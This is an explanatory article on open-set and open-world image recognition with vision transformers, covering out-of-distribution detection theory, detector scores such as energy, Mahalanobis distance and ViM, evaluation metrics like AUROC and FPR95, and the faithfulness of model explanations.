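# Open-world visual recognition and interpretable vision transformers

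## What closed-set and open-world recognition ask of a vision transformer

Image classification means naming what a picture shows. The usual tool is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers adjust these numbers using labelled photographs until the network's answers match the labels. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, is one design for such a network. Anyone who uses one has to ask what it will do with an object outside its training classes, and whether a person can find out why it gave a particular answer.

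A classifier trained to recognize only cats, dogs and cars will mislabel a horse as one of the three. Many tests don't expose this error because they only use images from the training classes, a setup called *closed-set recognition*. In *open-set recognition*, the test also includes other classes, and the system must name the cats, dogs and cars correctly while rejecting horses as unknown. *Open-world recognition* adds a further stage, in which someone labels the rejected horses and the system learns "horse" as a fourth class. Classes the system has learned are *known classes*, and all others are *unknown classes*.

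Researchers usually create unknown classes by leaving some classes out of training. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained on the first six (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog) and kept frogs, horses, ships and trucks for the test as the unknown classes.

The open-set problem got its formal definition from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They observed that almost all experiments in the field had been closed-set, and they separated two words that people tend to use interchangeably. Classification, on their usage, picks among a given set of classes. Recognition picks out a few classes from a much larger space of things that the system cannot name. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

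$$\text{openness} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the system has to identify. With three training classes, the same three as targets, and no others in the test, openness is 0%. It rises to about 32% if the test contains ten classes and about 76% if it contains a hundred. The square root is there only to make the figure climb gradually. The formula counts classes but does not measure what they look like, so adding seven breeds of wolf to the cat-dog-car problem makes it as open as adding seven kinds of teapot. This is a limitation, since the wolves are surely harder to reject.

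Bendale and Boult (2014) defined open-world recognition in *Towards Open World Recognition*. Their system has a recognition function that returns a class number, or zero for "unknown", a labelling process that names the rejected images, and a learning function that adds the newly named classes to the recogniser. They wanted the learning to be incremental because retraining a thousand-class network took days on the hardware of the time. Ideally, they wrote, all three steps would be automatic, but they assumed that people would do the labelling. Under this definition, an unknown class such as "horse" becomes known once people have labelled enough examples and the system has learned from them.

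### New classes and new appearances

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) distinguishes two ways an image can be unfamiliar to a classifier. *Semantic shift* is a change in which classes are present, and *covariate shift* is a change in how known classes look. In the paper's example, a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day faces semantic shift when a bicycle appears and covariate shift when night falls. The paper defines the two shifts by separating the image attributes that fix a class, such as the shape of a bird's beak, from those that can vary freely without changing it. Semantic shift alters the distribution of the class-fixing attributes, and covariate shift alters the distribution of the rest.

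In practice, shifts in the classes and shifts in the images tend to occur together. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that changing the classes automatically changes the images too. Wang and his co-authors note that a popular test, which shows photographs of places to a network trained on the object collection ImageNet, mixes both shifts, so they assembled separate datasets for each.

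*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the broader name for deciding whether an input differs in kind from the training data. It overlaps heavily with open-set recognition and differs largely in testing habits. OOD researchers test with unfamiliar images from a different dataset, while open-set researchers use images from different categories.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar object whose appearance has changed, such as the night-time car. Wang and his co-authors would like a warning, because the classifier is likely to do worse in the dark. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large shared benchmark, hold that a blurry dog should be classified as a dog and that rejecting it is an error. Both positions are reasonable for some purpose, but a detector that does well under one can do badly under the other. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution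 Detection* (2022) reported that the leading detectors of its day relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily reject known classes in an unusual style. For detecting unfamiliar *objects*, the relevant change is semantic shift, and covariate shift mostly causes false alarms.

Unknown classes also differ in difficulty. A *near unknown* closely resembles a known class, as a wolf resembles a dog, and a *far unknown* does not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and his co-authors count other collections of everyday objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, they could not clearly separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped datasets by how hard they were to detect. This puts the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist in the far group. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like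 Models* (2025), a survey that groups datasets by similarity of meaning, lists the same photographs as near. Results on "near" unknowns are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were used.

### Two numbers for a detector

Nearly all detectors give each image a familiarity score and reject those that score below a threshold. Suppose the cat-dog-car system scores twenty images of known classes and ten of horses, as follows.

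| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| 15 known images | 0.9 |
| 4 known images | 0.6 |
| 1 known image (a dog in the dark) | 0.2 |
| 3 horses | 0.7 |
| 7 horses | 0.4 |

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random known image scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. The 20 known images and 10 horses here form 200 pairs. The fifteen high scorers score above every horse (150 pairs), the four images at 0.6 score above only the seven low-scoring horses (28 pairs), and the dark dog outscores none. The AUROC is therefore 178 out of 200, or 89%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100% (Hendrycks and Gimpel, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016).

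*FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unknown images the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better. In this example, the system accepts nineteen of the twenty known images at a threshold of 0.6. It also accepts three of the ten horses, so FPR95 is 30%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the Hendrycks and Gimpel method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using TinyImageNet crops as the unknown images. AUROC was 95.3%, which sounds close to solved, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so the detector accepted about one unknown image in three as known. FPR95 is the more sobering figure, and probably the more useful one, for somebody choosing a threshold for a working camera.

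Papers disagree about which images count as "positive", so figures with similar names may not be comparable. Liang and his co-authors treat known images as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and his co-authors treat unknown images as positive, so their figure of almost the same name is the share of known images that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the example, catching at least 95% of the ten horses means catching all ten. That takes a threshold above 0.7, which wrongly rejects five of the twenty known images, giving 25% instead of the 30% that the first convention gives for the same scores. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

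### From patches to class scores

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network built to translate sentences. The vision transformer (ViT), from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), keeps as much of that design as possible but takes pieces of an image in place of words. The numbers below are for ViT-Base, the smallest of the three main sizes, which has 86 million parameters.

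The network first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch is a list of 768 numbers. A learned matrix converts each list into a vector called a *token*, which in this model also has length 768. The network then adds a *class token* at the front, which starts out the same for every image and doesn't come from a patch. The network uses it to collect evidence for the decision.

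So far nothing records where a patch came from, so the network adds a learned position vector to each token. Without these vectors, shuffling the patches of the horse would not change the final scores.

The 197 tokens now pass through twelve layers, each of which has two parts. In *self-attention*, tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, and stacks these as the rows of three tables, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then computes

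$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^T$ contains one number for every pair of tokens, large when the query of one matches the key of the other. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of all the values. A patch with the horse's ear can in this way take in information from a patch with its hoof at the far side of the picture, even in the first layer. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is there because, as Vaswani and his co-authors suspected, long vectors produce large products, which push the softmax to extremes where the network learns very slowly.

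Each layer of ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, called *heads*, in parallel and merges their results. Each head has its own matrices, with $d = 64$. The other part of the layer is a small two-step network that processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token rather than overwriting it, so information can also travel up through the layers without passing through attention.

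After the twelfth layer, the network discards everything except the class token. A final linear layer multiplies it by a table of weights to produce one score, or *logit*, for each known class. For the horse, the logits might be 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car. Another softmax converts them to 67%, 24% and 9%. The known classes share the full 100% whatever the picture shows, because the layer has no output for "none of these".

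The model uses the list of known classes only in this last step. Dosovitskiy and his co-authors trained the body of the network on very large collections, then replaced the final layer with a new one that had an output for each class in the new task. An object can therefore be unknown to the classifier even if the body of the network processed thousands of pictures of it earlier, which complicates any claim that a model has detected something truly new. Their best model classified 88.55% of ImageNet test images correctly, but this closed-set score doesn't measure what the model would do with a horse if the list had no class for horses.

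### What an explanation is for

Suppose the system has called the horse a dog with 67% confidence. The engineer who built it may want to know whether the network used the animal or the grass behind it, since a classifier that relies on grass will fail on a beach. Someone who has to act on the answer only wants grounds for accepting or overruling this one label. When the object is unfamiliar, an explanation would be most useful if it showed that the evidence for "dog" is weak, or odd in a way a person would spot.

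A *post-hoc explanation* is computed for a model that was not designed to provide one. A typical example is a heat map of the image regions supposed to have mattered most. A *built-in explanation* consists of the quantities from which the model computes its decision. For example, if a bird classifier can only reach "cardinal" by adding up scores for a red crest, a black face and so on, those scores are the explanation.

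*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's output. An explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful. For example, a heat map that highlights a horse's legs beside the label "dog" suggests that the model responded to a four-legged animal. But if painting over the legs doesn't change the logit for "dog", that explanation is probably false. A printout of all 86 million parameters and every multiplication would be faithful but useless. Built-in explanations have an advantage in faithfulness, though a smaller one than it may appear. Although the "red crest" score is part of the sum, the network may have learned to raise it for any red blob, in which case its name is misleading.

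When Vaswani and his co-authors introduced the transformer, they mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention. Dosovitskiy and his co-authors later traced attention from the output back to the image and concluded that the model attends to regions relevant to the class. Their maps are suggestive, but ViT-Base has 144 heads, each with its own table of weights, and attention is only one of the routes by which information reaches the class token. A map distilled from those tables therefore needs to be tested for faithfulness, not just inspected.

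These questions need different kinds of evidence. Mathematical results can establish when it is possible to reject unknown classes, under assumptions that a real camera may not satisfy. Benchmarks measure error rates, but only for the unknown classes their makers chose. Records from deployed systems show what appeared in front of the camera and what followed, though they seldom include a count of the cases that went well. To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, experimenters alter the image or a quantity inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Studies with volunteers measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one.

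An explanation can pass the faithfulness test on cats and dogs and still not help when a model trained only on those classes is given a horse. Researchers can test whether an inspectable model is better at flagging unfamiliar objects by comparing its AUROC and FPR95 on such objects with those of an ordinary model. Testing whether it helps people flag them requires showing participants the horse, the label "dog" and the explanation, then counting how many reject the label.

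## What theory says about recognising the unknown

The cat-dog-car classifier has no output for "none of these". Engineers could add one, but they couldn't collect training examples of everything that isn't a cat, a dog or a car. The usual substitute is to treat an image as unknown when the top class's probability falls below a threshold, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector does.

A threshold on probability has a basic weakness, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 5 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car. The probability of "dog" is

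$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{1}+e^{0}}=\frac{148.4}{152.1}\approx 0.976$$

Now suppose a photograph of a horse gets logits of 1, −3 and −4:

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}}=\frac{2.718}{2.786}\approx 0.976$$

The evidence for "dog" has fallen from 5 to 1, yet the probability hasn't moved. Every logit is 4 lower, so every term shrinks by the same factor, and the factor cancels. A probability of 97.6% means that "dog" is far ahead of "cat" and "car". It does not mean that the picture looks much like a dog. (A detector that thresholds the largest logit, not the largest probability, would tell these two images apart.)

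Bendale and Boult returned to this problem in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) and found that thresholding the softmax improved open-set recognition somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", artificial patterns that mean nothing to a person but still get a confident label. They also pointed out that no deep network of the time, with or without a threshold, satisfied the formal definition of open-set recognition, which is based on a quantity called open space risk.

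### Labels that reach too far

Scheirer and colleagues started from the idea that a label should not extend indefinitely far from the examples that justify it. They called the region far from all known data *open space*, and defined the open space risk of a recogniser $f$ for one class, such as "dog", as

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the system labels $x$ "dog" and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the open space that the system labels "dog", and $S_O$ is a ball large enough to contain both $O$ and all the training examples of dogs. The ratio is the share of the space labelled "dog" that lies far from any of those examples.

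Suppose the system measures a single feature. The training dogs fill the range from 2 to 4, anything from 1 to 5 counts as near them, and the ball runs from −100 to 100. A rule that labels every value above 0 "dog" covers a length of 100, of which 96 is open space, so its risk is 96%. A rule that labels values between 0 and 6 "dog" covers a length of 6, of which 2 is open space, so its risk is 33%. Narrowing the range to 2.5 to 3.5 reduces the risk to zero, but the rule then rejects some of the training dogs.

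Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as minimising a sum:

$$\arg\min_f\;\{R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)\}$$

$R_E$ is the error on the training data, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of that error. A recogniser accepts unknown objects if the region it assigns to a class is too large, and rejects unusual members of the class if the region is too small.

The linear support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, does badly by this measure. It separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", however far from the boundary it lies. In the paper's illustration, a raccoon falls on that side and is labelled a dog. The paper adds a second flat boundary so that only the space between the two counts as "dog". The final linear layer of a vision transformer also draws flat boundaries. For deep networks, Bendale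 and Boult proposed OpenMax, a layer that uses the pattern of activations near the end of the network to estimate the probability that an input is unknown. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* proves that OpenMax's open space risk is bounded.

Open space risk measures volume, but real unknown objects aren't spread evenly through feature space. A wolf probably lies close to the training dogs, outside open space, so a recogniser with no open space risk could still classify every wolf as a dog. Scheirer and colleagues presented their formula as only one possibility and noted that it leaves out how common each class is.

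### Confidence far from the data

For a large family of networks, confidence rises towards 100% far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is *piecewise affine*, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

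To see why the result follows, take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line and, since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose the rates are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, ignoring the constants. At $\alpha=10$ the logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the top probability is 67%. At $\alpha=100$ they are 30, 20 and 10, and it is 99.995%. Formally, for almost every $x$ and any $\epsilon>0$, there is an $\alpha$ and a class $k$ such that

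$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon$$

where $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common adjustment known as temperature scaling, only means that the input has to travel further before the same thing happens.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider true of practically any trained network. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not directly apply to images. It does not cover the vision transformer (ViT) either, because attention weights depend on the tokens they multiply, which means the network is not piecewise affine. The theorem therefore points to a possible failure in ViTs but does not prove that it occurs.

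Not all classifiers are overconfident in this way. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network, which adds up contributions that fade with distance from each training example, gives nearly equal probabilities to all its classes once an input is far enough from all the training examples. They also trained ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on noise images, which lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually outweighs all the original ones as the input moves away from the data. A "none of these" output can therefore handle inputs far from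 the training data, but unknowns closer to it, such as the wolf, are still a problem.

### When detection is learnable

Perhaps a better training method would solve the whole problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any method could, using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when a learner reliably improves with data. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled images from known classes. It outputs a rule that names a known class or answers "unknown". The test then mixes known and unknown images in a proportion that the algorithm does not know. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm satisfies

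$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

$R_D$ is a rule's average loss on the test mixture $D$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of available rules, such as those a given network design can express. The bracket measures how much worse the algorithm does than the best available rule. The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every mixture considered, so the algorithm must handle all the unknown classes in those mixtures without an example of any.

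The main obstacle is overlap, where an image could come from either a known or an unknown class. Suppose a classifier is trained on dogs, wolves are the unknown class, and a tenth of the pictures of each are indistinguishable grey shapes at dusk. If the classifier gets every other image right, accepting the grey shapes as dogs produces errors only on wolves, while rejecting them produces errors only on dogs. When wolves make up 1% of the test images, accepting gives an overall error rate of 0.1% and rejecting gives 9.9%. When wolves make up 90%, accepting gives 9% and rejecting gives 1%. The better choice depends on how common wolves are, which the classifier can't learn from training images of dogs.

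Fang and colleagues proved that, for one fixed pair of known and unknown distributions, detection is learnable exactly when no such compromise is necessary:

$$\inf_{h}R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_{h}R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_{h}R^{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for all }\alpha\in[0,1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of unknown images, $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the risks on known and unknown images, and $R^{\alpha}$ is their weighted average. The equation holds if a single available rule can come arbitrarily close to the best results on known and unknown images at once. In the dusk example, the right side is 0 because one rule can be perfect on known images and another on unknown images. The left side is the smaller of $\alpha/10$ and $(1-\alpha)/10$. The two sides differ, so detection is not learnable there. It follows that no algorithm can learn detection over *all* possible distributions,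 unless the available rules all accept and reject the same inputs.

A second impossibility theorem shows that learning can be impossible even when known and unknown images never overlap. It assumes that at least one available rule rejects each input, that there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept, and that the rules have finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. Here it means, roughly, that there is always some arrangement of known and unknown points that no available rule can separate, so the best compromise again depends on $\alpha$.

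The theorems that show detection is learnable depend on assumptions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also proves that, with one known class, finitely many possible inputs and no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the available rules include nearly every conceivable one. For fully connected ReLU networks without overlap, a large enough network exists if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, provided that confusing two known classes is penalised no more than rejecting a known image. Digital photographs technically meet the finiteness condition. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 colour values, usually with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images is finite, but it has more than 360,000 digits. The guarantee may require training data on that scale, which would make it of little practical use.

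If every unknown image lies at least some fixed distance from every known one, detection is learnable with a suitable set of rules. Fang and colleagues use this separation to define far unknowns formally. They note that a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance to training examples, then succeeds in the limit, as long as the input space is closed and bounded and the known classes are learnable. Near unknowns may overlap with known classes, so detecting them may not be learnable, and Fang and colleagues leave a proper theory of this case as an open question.

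These results are severe partly because of how learnability is defined. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that the theory is much more pessimistic than practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one bound has to cover all cases, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. Under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper gives working algorithms for the learnable cases. This may be of limited help to an engineer, because a method can be guaranteed to succeed eventually without anyone knowing how many images it will need.

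### Which features survive training

A clear photograph of a dog is not also a photograph of a cat, so images of different classes should overlap only when they are dark, distant or ambiguous. But most detectors use the vector near the end of the network, or the logits computed from it, rather than the pixels. Two quite different photographs can produce almost the same vector, so a network can create overlap that the images didn't have.

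*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that logit-based detectors succeed mainly because unfamiliar objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new. Each number in an object's vector measures a learned feature, and a logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. In the softmax example, the dog's logit of 5 might be 2 for a muzzle, 2 for paws and 1 for fur, while the horse's logit of 1 comes from fur alone, with no term in the sum for hooves.

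Their evidence begins with a count. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, and images of the four remaining classes about six. A second experiment blurred the main object in each photograph while leaving the background sharp, to find out which features depended on the object. For the unknown image with the lowest top logit, Dietterich and Guyer then compared each feature's contribution with its average for known images. Features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for a drop of 6.2 in the logit. Features that normally count against the class when the object is missing accounted for another 1.1, and everything else for under 0.2. Across all 857 unknown images, weaker responses from the supporting features explained nearly all the variation in the detector's score. (In these networks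 the weights of each feature summed to almost zero across the classes, so real logits don't all drop together as neatly as in the softmax example.)

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look unknown. As predicted, blurring the known objects cut AUROC from 67% to 54%. The hypothesis also implies that a model will classify a picture of a dog beside an unfamiliar animal as known, because the dog supplies all the familiar features. To avoid this, Dietterich and Guyer suggested detecting the objects first and scoring each one separately. Their experiments used convolutional networks, so the evidence for transformers is indirect.

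*Neural collapse* leads to a more worrying prediction, that training can remove the information a network needs to recognise unfamiliar classes. It appears when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images. The final vectors of all the images in a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out as evenly as they can. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, which occupies two dimensions of a vector that may have 768. Muzzle length varies among cats but does not help separate a cat from a truck, so a fully collapsed network would have removed it from the final vector, even though it would help tell a cat from an unfamiliar dog. The same idea has motivated a detector built on readable concepts.

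*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result much like this prediction. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with about 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The dogs' feature vectors fell almost entirely among the cats'. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the nearest class average relative to the usual spread of the features, had an AUROC of 53.7%, where chance is 50%. The features gave the detector almost no information for separating dogs from cats, but the experiment did not measure collapse, so the network may have discarded the difference or never learned it.

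The familiarity hypothesis and neural collapse are compatible, but they imply different positions for an unknown object. Dietterich and Guyer plotted the vectors of their six-class network and found that the known classes formed separate clusters, while most unknown images fell in the otherwise empty middle, where a detector can find them. An unknown object that shares the features of one known class can instead fall inside that class's cluster. Near unknowns are presumably the most likely to do so.

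### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues use the case of the dogs among the cats to argue against most methods in the field. A distance-based detector measures whether an image has unusual features, while a logit-based detector measures whether the network's output is ambiguous between known classes. Neither quantity is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution, so they argue that refining either kind of score will not fix the method.

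The mismatch causes errors on both known and unknown images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network has low confidence in any one class even though the images are known. Logit-based detectors separated these images from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The network was also as confident about striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about known images. Across 14 models, including vision transformers, the logit-based methods had an average FPR95 above 60%.

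Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error is unavoidable. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of both known and unknown images, which gave this "oracle" information that no real detector has, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. For ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained by the DINOv2 method on internet-scale data, that error was still above 5% on a difficult set of near unknowns. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a curved boundary might separate vectors that a linear one cannot. Their other finding seems more important for transformers. Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the most useful directions in the vector improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the ViTs this closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. The vectors therefore contained most of the information the detector needed, but finding the right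 directions required examples of the unknown images, and directions chosen for one unknown collection made detection worse on others.

Adding an explicit "unknown" class worked only for objects like the ones used to train it. In one test, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training examples of "unknown" were cups and skyscrapers. The network could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

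Another fix is to model the known images directly and reject those to which the model assigns low probability. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which a perfect model detects unknown images less well than a wrong one. Suppose images have a single feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for known images and around 2 for unknown ones. A perfect model of the known images assigns −2 and 2 the same probability density, though an image at −2 is far more likely to be known. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, assigns lower density to higher values and so separates the two groups better, with an AUROC of about 92% against 86% for the perfect model. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (Yang et al., 2025) proves that label-free detection also fails when the training objective shares no information with the labels that define the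 known classes.

Existing detectors can still be useful even if all of this is true. A thermometer doesn't measure infection, but it helps doctors because fever and infection often go together. Showing that a detector measures the wrong quantity proves that it will sometimes fail, but not that it fails often. The argument is also strongest for networks trained only on the known classes, and engineers can train on other classes too. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and then on the same 10 plus 80 others, scoring only the original 10 each time. AUROC on a further 10 unseen classes rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. Li and colleagues concede that broad pre-training generally helps, though their result for the very large transformer shows that errors remain.

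Some apparent failures may also be due to errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which largely supports Li and colleagues, found a benchmark whose "unknown" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this mistake raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

The reply rebuts the claim that the whole enterprise is misconceived, but not the narrower claim that nothing makes a network trained on a few classes learn what sets other things apart from them. Li and colleagues recommend instead estimating the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. But as their own use of Bayes' rule shows, that probability depends on how likely the image would be among unknown objects, which has to be assumed because training images of known classes don't contain that information. Similarly, Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm comes with a general guarantee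 unless something is assumed about the unknown classes, such as a minimum distance from the known ones.

None of the theorems gives the rate at which real photographs cause these failures. An impossibility result over a large set of distributions needs only one bad case, which may never arise for a given camera but may arise every night for one on a farm with wolves nearby. The oracle's 5% was measured on ImageNet and one collection of unknown images, and could differ on others. How often a detector fails depends on which unfamiliar objects appear and how closely they resemble the known classes, so researchers can only determine the failure rate by testing on images.

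## Benchmark experiments on classifiers with a fixed list of classes

To test a detector, researchers either train a classifier without some classes and test it on images that include those classes, or test a pretrained classifier on images that include classes outside its list. They then compute AUROC and FPR95 from the familiarity scores.

Most current detectors can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it, so comparing them takes little compute. Bhatti and colleagues compared four of them on CIFAR-10. They froze three pretrained networks and trained only a final linear layer on the six known classes, then computed each detector's score for the same test images. Within one network, the detectors differ only in how they turn its vectors and logits into a score.

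### Six familiarity scores

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists many of the common formulas side by side. In the versions below, $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $a$ is the vector that enters the final layer (in a vision transformer, the class token after the last layer), and a higher score means a more familiar image.

*Maximum softmax* is Hendrycks and Gimpel's score, the probability of the top class:

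$$S=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Maximum logit* leaves out the softmax and so keeps the overall size of the logits:

$$S=\max_k z_k$$

*Energy* combines all the logits:

$$S=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The dog and the horse that had the same softmax probability have energies of 5.02 and 1.02. Energy is usually close to the maximum logit, but it also increases with the other logits. Logits of 3, 0 and 0 give an energy of 3.1, while logits of 3, 3 and 3 give 4.1.

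The other three scores use the vector $a$ itself. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far it lies from the nearest class average:

$$S=\max_c\,-(a-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary within a class. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the average dog by 2 units in only the first feature is one standard deviation away and scores −1. A difference of 2 units in only the second is four standard deviations and scores −16. A variant, *relative Mahalanobis distance*, compares the distance to a class with the distance to the training images as a whole. This reduces the influence of features that carry no information about the classes.

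*Nearest neighbour* scales every vector to length 1 and finds the closest training image:

$$S=-\min_i\|\tilde a-\tilde a_i\|$$

Bhatti and colleagues averaged the distances to the five closest training vectors. This method requires no assumption about the shape of a class, but the system must store and search the training vectors.

*ViM*, or virtual-logit matching, subtracts a penalty from the energy:

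$$S=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}-\alpha\|a^{\perp}\|$$

To find the penalty, engineers compute the main directions in which the training vectors vary and remove the components of $a$ along them. The penalty is the length of the remainder $a^{\perp}$ times a constant $\alpha$, which puts it on the same scale as the logits. With an energy of 5, a remainder of length 2 and $\alpha=1.5$, the score is $5 - 1.5 \times 2 = 2$. An unfamiliar animal can therefore have a high logit for "dog" and still score low if its vector has a large component in directions in which the training vectors barely vary.

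The best score depends on the network. Bhatti and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than guessing on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with an AUROC of 48.1%. It reached 87.7% on the vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Energy varied less, with 64.6% on ResNet-50 and 87.5% on the CLIP transformer. Both networks had almost certainly been trained on images of frogs and trucks earlier, so these classes were new only to the final layer.

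Several leading detectors edit the vector before computing the energy. One of them, ASH-S, sets the weaker activations to zero and multiplies the rest by a factor that depends on the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those kept. Guglielmo and Masana report that, with ImageNet as the known classes, its average AUROC was 89.7% on ResNet-50 but 22.7% on the transformer ViT-B/16. An AUROC that far below 50% means that the detector usually ranks unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

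This happens because ViT-B/16 keeps negative activations, which can make the sum of all activations small or even negative, so the factor no longer works as intended. ResNet-50 replaces negative activations with zero, so the ratio is always at least 1. A detector's results on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a transformer.

### Do better classifiers reject more unknowns?

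Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. On the small benchmarks then in use, closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Across many network designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were less similar. Among five sizes of ResNet, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

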